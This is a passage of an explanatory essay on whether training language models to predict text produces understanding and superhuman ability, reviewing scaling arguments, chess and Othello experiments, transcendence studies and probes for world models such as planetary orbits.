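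Researchers tested 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits generated by simple programs. They compared the models with a rule that predicts each digit from a running count of the digits so far. If a predictor blends several methods and gives this rule a weight of 10%, its total loss can never exceed the rule's by more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, however long the stream. After 24 digits, the best language model's total loss exceeded the rule's by 4.5 bits, and the median model's by 36.5 bits. The models assigned some probability to continuations that the programs never produce, and there was no clear sign that larger models came closer to the ideal.

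The models in this test were small by the standards of 2026, and streams of digits are unlike most of their training text. Zenil and colleagues also accept that a network may learn real algorithms while reducing its loss. Their result undermines the idea that training on text automatically approximates ideal induction, but it does not show how much reasoning a particular model has learned.

### Branwen's doubts and the evidence from GPT-3

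Branwen writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the pretraining thesis, though logically sound, never convinced him and felt like a magic trick. Other methods also solve intelligence in theory, but they need a computer larger than the universe. He saw several ways it could fail. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or models many orders of magnitude larger. The networks in use might be unable to learn abstractions at any size, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

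GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen writes that GPT-3's loss was roughly half of GPT-2's, and asks what a further fall of about 30% would bring. His case that the thesis works in practice therefore depends heavily on how much ability the fall in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 produced.

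The two losses appear to be in different units, however. For GPT-2 he takes the base-2 logarithm of 10, which gives 3.32 bits per token. For GPT-3 he uses a fitted formula:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is the computing used in training, and for GPT-3 the formula gives 1.73. Scaling formulas of this kind normally give nats. If the figure were in bits, it would equal only 1.2 nats, well below the floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats that later researchers estimated, although on different text. Converted to the same unit, the comparison looks like this:

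| Model | Bits per token | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| GPT-3 | 2.50 | 1.73 |

On these figures, GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. The estimate is rough, since Branwen read GPT-2's figure from a graph and the two losses may have been measured on different text. The correction makes the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 more impressive, because they came from a smaller fall in loss. It also makes the further fall he asked about slightly larger than the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He expected that further fall to take about a thousand times as much computing. But his formula has no term for the entropy floor and predicts that the loss would eventually reach zero, so it probably makes further progress look too easy.

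The conversion also casts doubt on Branwen's benchmark for human readers. At four to five characters per token, 2.5 bits per token is 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character, which is below the 0.7 he gives for people. Yet GPT-3 made errors that no attentive reader would make. The comparison is imprecise, because the texts differ and people can't state exact probabilities for each letter. But a model can match the human average with a different mix of strengths, for instance by recalling far more names and phrases while reasoning less well. Branwen claims that a model matching the human average would understand everything, but this assumes that it predicts every string as well as a person does, which an average does not establish.

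### Compression without understanding

The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), agreed in *larger language models may disappoint you* that loss would keep falling and that a model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities, but disagreed about how quickly this would happen. The most important abilities might depend on the last small reduction in loss before it reaches its floor, a difference too small to distinguish from noise on an ordinary test set. If the deepest understanding comes from the last bits, it would then be slow to arrive, because those bits take the most computing to learn. By Branwen's formula, halving GPT-3's loss would take about 2.2 million times as much computing.

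In the comments on the post, nost added the more fundamental objection that a model can compress what it does not understand. Nost did not understand Alexander Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry well enough to summarise it, but could still make the file much smaller with gzip, an ordinary compression program. A language model might do something similar on a larger scale. It would first learn reliable rules, such as those of syntax, and then use them to store an enormous number of texts in compressed form. It would continue a new text by combining the stored texts that resemble it. With so many texts, accidental features would cancel out and deeper patterns would reinforce each other, so the output would often look like reasoning.

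On this account, learning an abstraction is hard for a transformer, and memorising many uses of it is much easier. Nost conceded that a model would eventually have to learn the abstraction or stop improving. But memorising could still improve its predictions so much that its failure to learn the abstraction might stay hidden for a long time, while its imitations of reasoning kept getting better.

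The objection challenges the claim that only modelling logic, causes and minds can remove the remaining loss. In nost's view, real abstractions are reliable, and an ability that depends on how a request is worded probably comes from compressed memories. A pseudonymous researcher called janus had already given an example of such an ability in the same discussion. GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain language, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python.

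The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but often failed to use the skill. To nost, the result suggested that the model was averaging over programming tutorials with short example lists. The percentages fit both readings. Tests with longer lists, or lists of unfamiliar kinds of object, would distinguish them better, because the model mostly could not sort such lists by drawing on tutorials alone.

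Janus also argued that models learn deep patterns by a different route from people. Models can imitate the style of famous authors before they can keep track of objects in a scene, so their knowledge looks shallow at first. By janus's account, GPT-2 had serious trouble with objects and GPT-3 had much less. Small gains in accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never succeeds, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. Janus also reported that GPT-3, with a good prompt, often reproduced janus's own chains of reasoning about unprecedented situations, and asked why the same steps should count as abstract reasoning in a person but not in a model.

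This last observation is hard to weigh because janus wrote the prompts and judged the results. The improvement with objects is stronger evidence against a permanent barrier, but nost expected imitations to improve too. The two agreed on many of the facts and differed mainly on how well a model could do with compressed memories before harder problems exposed the gaps.

### How the 2021 forecast has fared

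Nost's post also predicted that larger language models would be useful and more reliable, but not "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. One reason was that BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks in OpenAI's comparison. The comparison favoured BERT-Large because its parameters had been adjusted for each task, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt. When nost published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, nost no longer fully supported some of its claims. Early results from a large set of tests had shown some abilities improving suddenly in the biggest models.

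By late 2026 the systems that grew out of these models were doing research mathematics, so the forecast had clearly failed for them. A reader commenting on *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* had already pointed to models that solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The post's author dismissed such results because the training data might contain similar problems. That explanation is less plausible for newer problems. The Olympiad sets new ones every year, and an open research problem has no published solution to memorise.

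It is less clear that lower prediction loss was responsible, because the newer systems differ from GPT-3 in more than size. They write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Nost had described much of nost's own thinking as a game between a "babbler" that produces ideas and a critic that rejects most of them, and took this as weak evidence that a language model works better as one part of a larger system. A model that drafts, checks and revises its work resembles this arrangement, even if the same network both produces and criticises the ideas. Zenil and colleagues go further, saying that the developers of Fable and Astra combine neural networks with explicit symbolic methods, and classing both systems as no longer purely statistical.

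The record since 2021 therefore refutes the prediction that nothing new would come of these models, and it makes it very unlikely that they are permanently unable to learn abstractions. It does not show that lowering prediction loss would have been enough by itself.

### The same chess games in two orders

Comparing GPT-2 with its successors cannot separate the effect of lower loss from everything else that changed. The chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, because the moves-first and board-first networks learned from the same games. The total entropy is the same in both orders:

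H(moves) + H(board | moves) = H(board) + H(moves | board)

H stands for entropy, and the bar means "given". The moves determine the final board, so the second term on the left is zero. A perfect predictor would have the same loss in either order, so any difference must come from the limits of the networks.

With little computing, the two groups had almost the same loss, probably because both had learned only surface statistics. The board-first networks had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity only with more computing. After training on 50,000 examples of each new task, they were no better than the other group at hard puzzles, which ask for the best moves, but they were significantly more accurate at judging positions. That task was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much.

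Finzi and colleagues conclude that working back from the board to the moves forces a network to represent the position more richly. The format of the tests may explain part of the board-first networks' advantage. The judging task presents a board and asks for a class, so it begins as their training data did, whereas the other networks had met boards only at the end of a game. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which were given as sequences of moves. But even if the board-first networks were better only at reading boards, they had still learned that structure better than the other networks, despite having a higher loss.

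A related pattern appears in results from an earlier study of language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. One training method kept shifting towards the kinds of text on which the model was improving fastest. Such text tends to have a higher loss because the model has more left to learn from it. Compared with ordinary sampling, the method gave higher epiplexity and better results on a set of seven tasks. It also gave lower loss on two other collections of web text, so prediction and ability improved together here, and only the loss on the training data was a poor guide to either.

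A network with a lower loss has therefore not always learned more structure. The comparison between the chess networks shows that how much a network learns depends on what it has to work out in order to predict, and that a lower loss can simply mean that the data left less to work out. It does not show a single model gaining structure while its own loss rises, because the networks had different prediction tasks.

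## Whether human-written data sets a ceiling

The chess networks in that experiment learned from games between people, and language models learn mostly from what people have written, so it seems that neither can become better than the people who supplied the data. The argument starts from the split of the expected loss into entropy and KL divergence, which shows that the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of the process that produced the text. If that process is people writing, the ideal model writes exactly as they do, mistakes included, and minimising the loss can't make it better than they are.

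*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves one version of the claim that human-written data sets a ceiling. It considers data from several experts, each equally likely to have answered any question. The ideal model then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If three chess players find the best move in a position 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model gives that move a probability of 40%. When the model picks moves at random according to its probabilities, its average score equals the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

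The view is still common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a learner that imitates can do no better than whoever it copies. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are more careful. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities, but think it unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. In their example, an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by running experiments and correcting their ideas. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 can't settle whether imitation has a ceiling, because those systems had also learned by reinforcement.

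### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, answered the ceiling argument in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Yudkowsky's reply is that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it, and the essay gives several kinds of example:

| Text | What the writer does | What the predictor has to do |
|---|---|---|
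| A product, then its two prime factors | Picks two primes and multiplies them | Factor the product |
| A scrambled code (a "hash"), then the original message | Runs the scrambling function | Reverse the function |
| The results section of a paper | Runs the experiment and reports it | Foresee the outcome |
| Speech containing a mistake | Makes the mistake | Work out which mistake this person will make |
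| Prose polished over several days | Drafts and revises | Predict each word in a short, fixed number of steps |

The prime factors example shows most clearly where the ceiling argument fails. A writer can choose 89 and 97 and easily multiply them to get 8,633, but a reader who sees 8,633 first has to factor it to know what comes next. The product determines the factors if the smaller always comes first, so their entropy given the product is zero. But a predictor that can't factor loses up to 3.3 bits on each digit of the first factor, or nearly 1,000 bits if that factor has 300 digits. Matching the probabilities of the process that wrote the list still gives the lowest loss, but the writer couldn't work out those probabilities from the product alone either.

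Similarly, people make mistakes without effort and usually without noticing, but predicting a particular person's mistake requires knowing both the right answer and how that person thinks. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who guesses which errors her character would make. She performs those errors but need not be prone to them herself.

Text also records much that its writers did not create. The blog post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between copies of the chess program Stockfish, which people have posted online. Stockfish plays far better than any person, and a model that could play at its level would predict those games better. The post suggests thinking of the whole universe as the author of the internet, with humans as the part that touches the keyboard. Readers of the post gave records of share prices as another example.

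This weakens Silver and Sutton's historical example. Kepler found the ellipse in Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars, so a model trained to predict those measurements would have predicted them better if it had found the ellipse, even before any author had. But old texts can't help where nobody had made the relevant measurements. No book from 1700 reports the experiments on light and atoms that led to quantum mechanics, so training a model on such books would have done little to favour that theory.

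The examples in the table establish only that prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. They don't establish that training will produce a model with abilities beyond that level, or that such a model will display those abilities when someone asks it to continue a human text. Yudkowsky says that a GPT model won't factor the products of large primes, and *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* allows that the networks in use might be unable to hold a good chess engine.

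Some readers thought Yudkowsky's essay made a stronger claim. It calls the training task harder than being a human, and its title describes the models themselves, although its argument concerns only the task they are trained on. In the comments, Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower claim that the task leaves room for improvement above human ability, as chess and calculating the digits of π do. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with that but replied that a system with limited resources may never improve that far.

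### Learning steps that the generator never takes

Finzi and colleagues tested the reply in cases where the whole generating process is known. Suppose that a program picks a hidden value z at random and computes the visible data y from it. To produce data, the program needs only one z and can work forwards. To give y a probability, a predictor has to allow for every z that could have led to it:

P(y) = Σ P(z) P(y | z), summed over all values of z

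A predictor with unlimited computing can invert a function using a program barely longer than the one that computes the function. It can try every input until one gives the right output, so the Kolmogorov complexity of a function and of its inverse differ by at most a constant. The ceiling argument is therefore partly right, since such a predictor needs almost no structure beyond that of the generating process. A predictor with limited computing can't try every input and may need other methods, which take more bits to describe.

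Finzi and colleagues' experiment, in which they hid part of a starting row for rule 30, shows how much computing it takes to try every possibility. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, and it could not go lower because the visible cells give no information about the hidden ones. To reach h bits, the network had to use the early cells of the row it was predicting to narrow down the hidden cells, then use what it had inferred to predict the rest of the row. The computing this took grew exponentially with h. The network's epiplexity also grew, because it had to learn this inference as well as the rule.

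In the experiment with a partly hidden table of probabilities, the program that generates the data never estimates anything. Epiplexity was higher when some of the table's eight rows were missing than when all or none were. Networks given a partial table had to learn both to read it and to estimate what was missing, whereas reading is enough when no rows are missing and only estimation helps when all of them are.

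The two tasks differ in how much a partial answer helps. If B has followed A in three of A's four appearances so far, a rough estimate of A's row already improves the next prediction, and every further symbol refines it. The same short method works for any missing row. Rule 30 mixes the hidden cells so thoroughly that no comparable shortcut is known, and searching soon takes more computation than is available. Factoring large numbers and reversing a hash are hard in the same way, and hash designers deliberately remove any partial clues.

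Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the amount of structure a computationally bounded predictor needs has no fixed limit relative to the length of the program that generated the data, even if the predictor has more computing time than the generator. If they are right, the simplicity of the data's source does not limit how much there is to learn from the data, although a particular model may still be unable to learn it.

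### Random number generators as a middle case

Computers make most of their "random" numbers by a fixed rule, and some of these rules lie between the two extremes. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c and keeps the remainder after division by m:

x(t + 1) = (a × x(t) + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. The numbers alternate between odd and even, though they look irregular. When they are written as four binary digits, the last digit repeats every two steps, the third every four, the second every eight and the first every sixteen. The last digits are therefore easier to predict, and a predictor can learn them first.

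Transformers can find such patterns from prediction alone. According to *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), they learned to use the prime factors of m and to represent numbers digit by digit. When m was unknown, they first estimated it from the sequence. The generator never factors m, so this is a small-scale counterpart of Yudkowsky's example, in which the predictor needs arithmetic that the producer of the data didn't use.

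*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studies a harder family of generators, which scramble the digits of a hidden number before releasing part of it. NumPy, a widely used software library, uses a large member of this family by default. Networks with up to about 50 million parameters learned to predict small versions, including sequences with values of a and c that were not in their training data. Published attacks require knowing a and m in advance, so here the networks went beyond what experts had described.

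The result also shows how quickly such an ability can reach its limits. To predict with 90% accuracy, a network had to see about ½√m numbers from the sequence, which is 128 numbers when m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 when m = 2²². If the same rule held for NumPy's default, where m = 2¹²⁸, the network would need about nine billion billion numbers. Training became difficult even at m = 2²⁰. From there upwards, training on the hard sequences alone barely reduced the loss within the training budget, although a lower loss was achievable. The researchers reached it by starting from a network trained on a smaller m and mixing in some of the easier sequences from that smaller version.

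Human writing probably contains prediction problems of every difficulty. A novel gives many partial clues to a character's motives, while the text around a password gives no clues to what it is. Training therefore rewards better prediction across a wide range of text, but this doesn't show which improvements a model has the resources to make.

### Foreseeing the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct test of Yudkowsky's example of the results section. The researchers took 200 abstracts from recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with a different but plausible outcome. They counted the version with the lower prediction loss as a language model's choice. The models chose the original 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists.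 Those who rated themselves most expert on a question reached 66.2%.

The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. The models also did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods, and clumsy editing can't explain most of their success. The models with only 7 billion parameters did about as well as the larger ones. These results are good evidence that a model trained on human writing can predict some things better than the people who write on the subject. They are weaker evidence of foresight, since choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than working out a result without options to choose from.

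Models did worse on later tests that demanded more. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) posed 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and some of the questions required a number or a written answer. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they thought least predictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they judged the outcome to be. A few models beat the experts on average, but a scientist would have had no way to tell which of the models' answers to trust.

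Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested AI models on whole scientific advances. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date only 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4 did no better on advances from before its training data ended, so the low score may not show a failure of foresight. The questions may have been hard for other reasons, such as small changes that made a true claim false. Whether an advance happens also depends on funding and luck, which no predictor could fully infer from earlier papers.

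Both tests used models weaker than the best of late 2026, so the scores are not evidence of a lasting limit. They do show that these models could not reliably predict results, even though training on each scientific paper had given them an incentive to do so.

### Outperforming every author in the data

A model can also surpass its sources without learning from any superhuman text. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

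Zhang and colleagues then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its possible answers. At 1 the model samples from its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable answer. At 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 above an opponent should take about 95% of the points.

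The mechanism is a majority vote. Suppose every player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and makes each of six blunders 10% of the time. A model that samples from these probabilities blunders as often as the players do, but one that always takes the most probable move never blunders in this position. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

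A vote removes only the mistakes on which players differ. If most players fall for the same trap, the model will too. The network trained on moves by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were too uniform. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in its data did vary less than those in the other two sets. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their result shows a model removing errors and is not evidence that it can find solutions an expert could not have devised.

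In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different parts of it and trained language models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly, through the same majority-vote effect as before.

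The vote fails when experts share the same misconceptions, but a model can still learn which experts to follow. In another test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. The proof that a model sampling from its probabilities can't beat the best expert doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to write on every question. In reality, lawyers write more about law than chemists do. If the people who write about a subject tend to know it, averaging over the text favours the right answers, and a model can be more accurate than any individual across all subjects combined.

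Neither method produces an answer that no expert knew. To test whether a model can do this, Abreu and colleagues used two-step questions, such as the birthplace of a book's author, where one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows where that person was born. Through prediction, a model with a billion parameters had learned nearly all of the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step.

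These experiments show that a model can outperform the individuals who wrote its data, but they don't show whether it can outperform all of them working together. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, which a higher level of understanding would require.

### Ability that a model does not show

A model may also have abilities that it doesn't use when it continues a human text. If the text is by a weak chess player, the most accurate prediction is a weak move. One reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* hoped that a future model would produce a valid proof if asked to continue the words "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively". But when the reader wrote this, every known text that claimed to prove the hypothesis was wrong or fictional, so an accurate predictor might well have produced another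 such text, even if it could have found a real proof.

Chess networks provide evidence that this happens. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) found that a network trained to predict games had an internal estimate of the players' skill. Adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the network's activity raised or lowered that estimate. In games that began with 20 random moves, raising it increased the win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish by a factor of up to 2.6. A likely explanation is that the random moves resembled poor play and the network continued at that level. In normal games, raising the estimate helped only slightly.

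*Playing Dumb* (2026) reports a related finding for Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves people of a given rating would make, including their mistakes. Maia-2 uses the same parameters at every rating, so researchers can compare its activity on the same board when it imitates a weak player and a strong one. They trained simple classifiers to read chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from that activity. Classifiers trained at one rating stayed accurate at others. When Maia-2 makes a weak player's move, it still represents concepts that the move doesn't reflect, much as Yudkowsky's actress knows better than her character.

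Both networks learned from human games, and neither study found hidden skill beyond the range of human players. Even so, a language model's ordinary continuations are a poor measure of what it has learned, because its score can change with the temperature, the wording of the prompt or an adjustment to its activations while its parameters stay the same.

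## What trained predictors have been found to learn

A model's ordinary output may not show everything it has learned, so researchers need other ways to find out whether training on prediction has produced the concepts that explain the data. The answers are clearest when researchers know exactly what process produced the data, as with a board game or a simulated planet. They can then check for a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of that process.

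In one kind of test, researchers try to read a variable, such as a planet's speed, from a network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing an input. They record the activations along with the variable's true value, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that estimates the variable from the activations. If the estimates are accurate on new inputs, the activations contain the variable.

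The other kind of test gives the network a few examples of a new task whose answers depend on the variable, then checks its predictions for the remaining cases. Those predictions reflect the network's inductive bias, which is what it tends to assume when the examples leave the answer open. A network that understood orbits in terms of forces should need only a few examples to predict forces. The two kinds of test have given opposite results for the same network.

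### The Othello board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole game so far. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and probes could recover the contents of the squares from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board position, the predicted moves changed to match. The result became the standard example of a world model that arises from prediction.

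In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a probe's success depends on how researchers describe the board, for example by the colour of each disc or by whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. In 2024, another group concluded that an Othello network relied on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that give the right answer in particular situations.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the inductive bias of five kinds of network. They trained each network on 20 million games, and at least 99% of its top predictions were legal moves. They then labelled every board 0 or 1 at random, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that bases its predictions on the board should predict the same label whenever two orders of play lead to the same board, and should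 often predict different labels for different boards.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer that had never seen an Othello game scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network any more likely to rely on the state of the board.

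In the same paper, however, a transformer trained to predict moves did better than an untrained one when the new task was to say which colour had more discs. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so that training had evidently taught it something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained one type of network to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

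### Beliefs about a hidden process

Predicting a whole game well requires knowing more than the legal next moves, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues worked out what a predictor needs to retain and looked for it in small transformers.

One of their examples is a source that repeats three steps: it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Suppose that an observer begins at an unknown step and sees a 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit, so the next digit is the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, the observer can be sure that the next digit is 0. The observer's probabilities for the possible steps, or hidden states, are called a belief state. Each new symbol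 changes them by a fixed rule:

new belief in state j = Σ (old belief in state i × probability that i emits the symbol and leads to j) ÷ probability of the symbol

An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the next digit is random. One who has seen only "10" doesn't know whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the predictions for later digits differ. A predictor that kept only its next-digit probabilities would lose accuracy later, so reaching the lowest loss requires keeping distinctions that don't yet affect the next digit. As *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes, these distinctions correspond to the states of Crutchfield's epsilon-machine.

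Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. For one three-state process, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear probe, fitted on 20% of the inputs, recovered the fractal from the network's 64 activations on the other 80%. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. During training, the probe became more accurate as the prediction loss fell.

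Another process emitted two random bits and then a third that showed whether they differed. The distances between activations closely matched the distances between belief states, with an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) of 0.95. The match with next-token probabilities was much worse, at 0.31. The network had retained information about the more distant future, although its training scored only the next token. But the experiment didn't test whether the network used what the probe found, and these processes are far simpler than text. For realistic data, the researchers expected a full set of beliefs to need more dimensions than a network has, so the network could hold only a compressed version.

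*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six openly available language models. The researchers put 20,000 symbols from a hidden process into the prompt, so each model had to work out the process as it read, without further training. Across 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed, the best probes reached an R² of between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then overwrote the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Predictions became much worse when they inserted an unrelated belief state, but only slightly worse when they inserted the appropriate one. This is good evidence that the models used these beliefs.

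The researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the result doesn't show how often such beliefs form. The models also didn't make full use of these beliefs. The main model, with nine billion parameters, typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols, although its activations contained enough information to do better.

### Orbits without Newton's law

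The planetary example tests whether prediction leads from a good description to a deeper one. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planets would not move.

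The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for short formulas that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's inverse-square law. Three of the formulas didn't include distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time, so the task was possible.

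These results show that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without readily applying Newton's law to a new task. They are weaker evidence about whether a lower loss forces a model to find deeper concepts. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws were therefore enough for perfect prediction, and discovering Newton's law could not have lowered the loss further.

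The force also depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again got a wrong formula. But two bodies that attract only each other still follow ellipses, so learning Newton's law would not have improved predictions in this version either.

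The researchers gave a similar task to three general language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, but was not told that these were forces, and had to supply the missing values. Most answers were poor, although the training text of such models describes Newton's law many times. The result illustrates the difference between knowing a law and recognising where it applies, though far stronger models have since appeared.

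### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argued that the extra training had damaged what it was meant to measure. They instead fitted a linear probe to the activations of the unchanged network. On 50 sets of systems outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the network after full further training.

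Researchers traced the network's loss of a general account of orbits to its later layers, where further training had weakened the information about speed and distance but left the information about mass intact. Every example in the extra training data had a star of the same mass, so the training did little to preserve a general account.

Further training can also make a network appear to have already learned a quantity when it hadn't. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted poorly and linear probes for energy found almost no trace of it. After full further training, the correlation rose to 0.71 because the networks had learned the energy during the test.

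The evidence from probes also needs caution. In the orbit experiment, the probe's average error was about a quarter of the true force. The formula that best described its estimates included the inverse square of the distance, but it added a term involving the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies by the masses. And a probe can read a variable from a network's activations even if that variable plays no part in the network's predictions.

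In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) searched for formulas based on a network's activations that stayed constant while a simulated pendulum swung, as its energy does. Even in untrained networks, the formulas had correlations of up to 0.91 with the energy. The energy can be calculated from the pendulum's position and speed, so any network that preserves both may allow a good estimate of it. A correlation of 0.91 with gravitational force could likewise reflect preserved information about position, so an untrained network would be a useful comparison there too.

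Bao then looked for stronger evidence. Three networks trained on video of the pendulum gave formulas with correlations between 0.967 and 0.975. Networks trained on a pendulum that gradually loses energy gave almost no correlation. When the three networks predicted 50 frames without seeing any new ones, the quantity that should have stayed constant drifted. Correcting the drift reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three, while imposing a random constraint typically raised it by more than half. In one of the three, though, a few random constraints did better than the correct one. The study covers only one simple system, but it shows how a network can learn a physical law and still make predictions that violate it.

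The tests can disagree because they measure different things. A probe shows that a variable is available, and editing the activations can show that the network uses it for its usual predictions. Neither shows that the network will rely on that variable in a new task, where another feature might fit the few examples just as well. A poor result on the new task doesn't show that the variable was missing. A world model that supports new kinds of reasoning should pass both kinds of test, and the orbit network has not done so.

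### Changing what the network can see

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) obtained accurate Newtonian forces from a transformer in *From Kepler to Newton*. They identified a fault in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The network began training without information about which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. They instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

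These changes made the network's predictions more accurate, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. Instead, it encoded the measurements of ellipses. Forces appeared when the researchers let it see only the last two positions. For a short time step, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With only two positions to work from, the network has to calculate the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With a hundred, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

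| Positions the network could see | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
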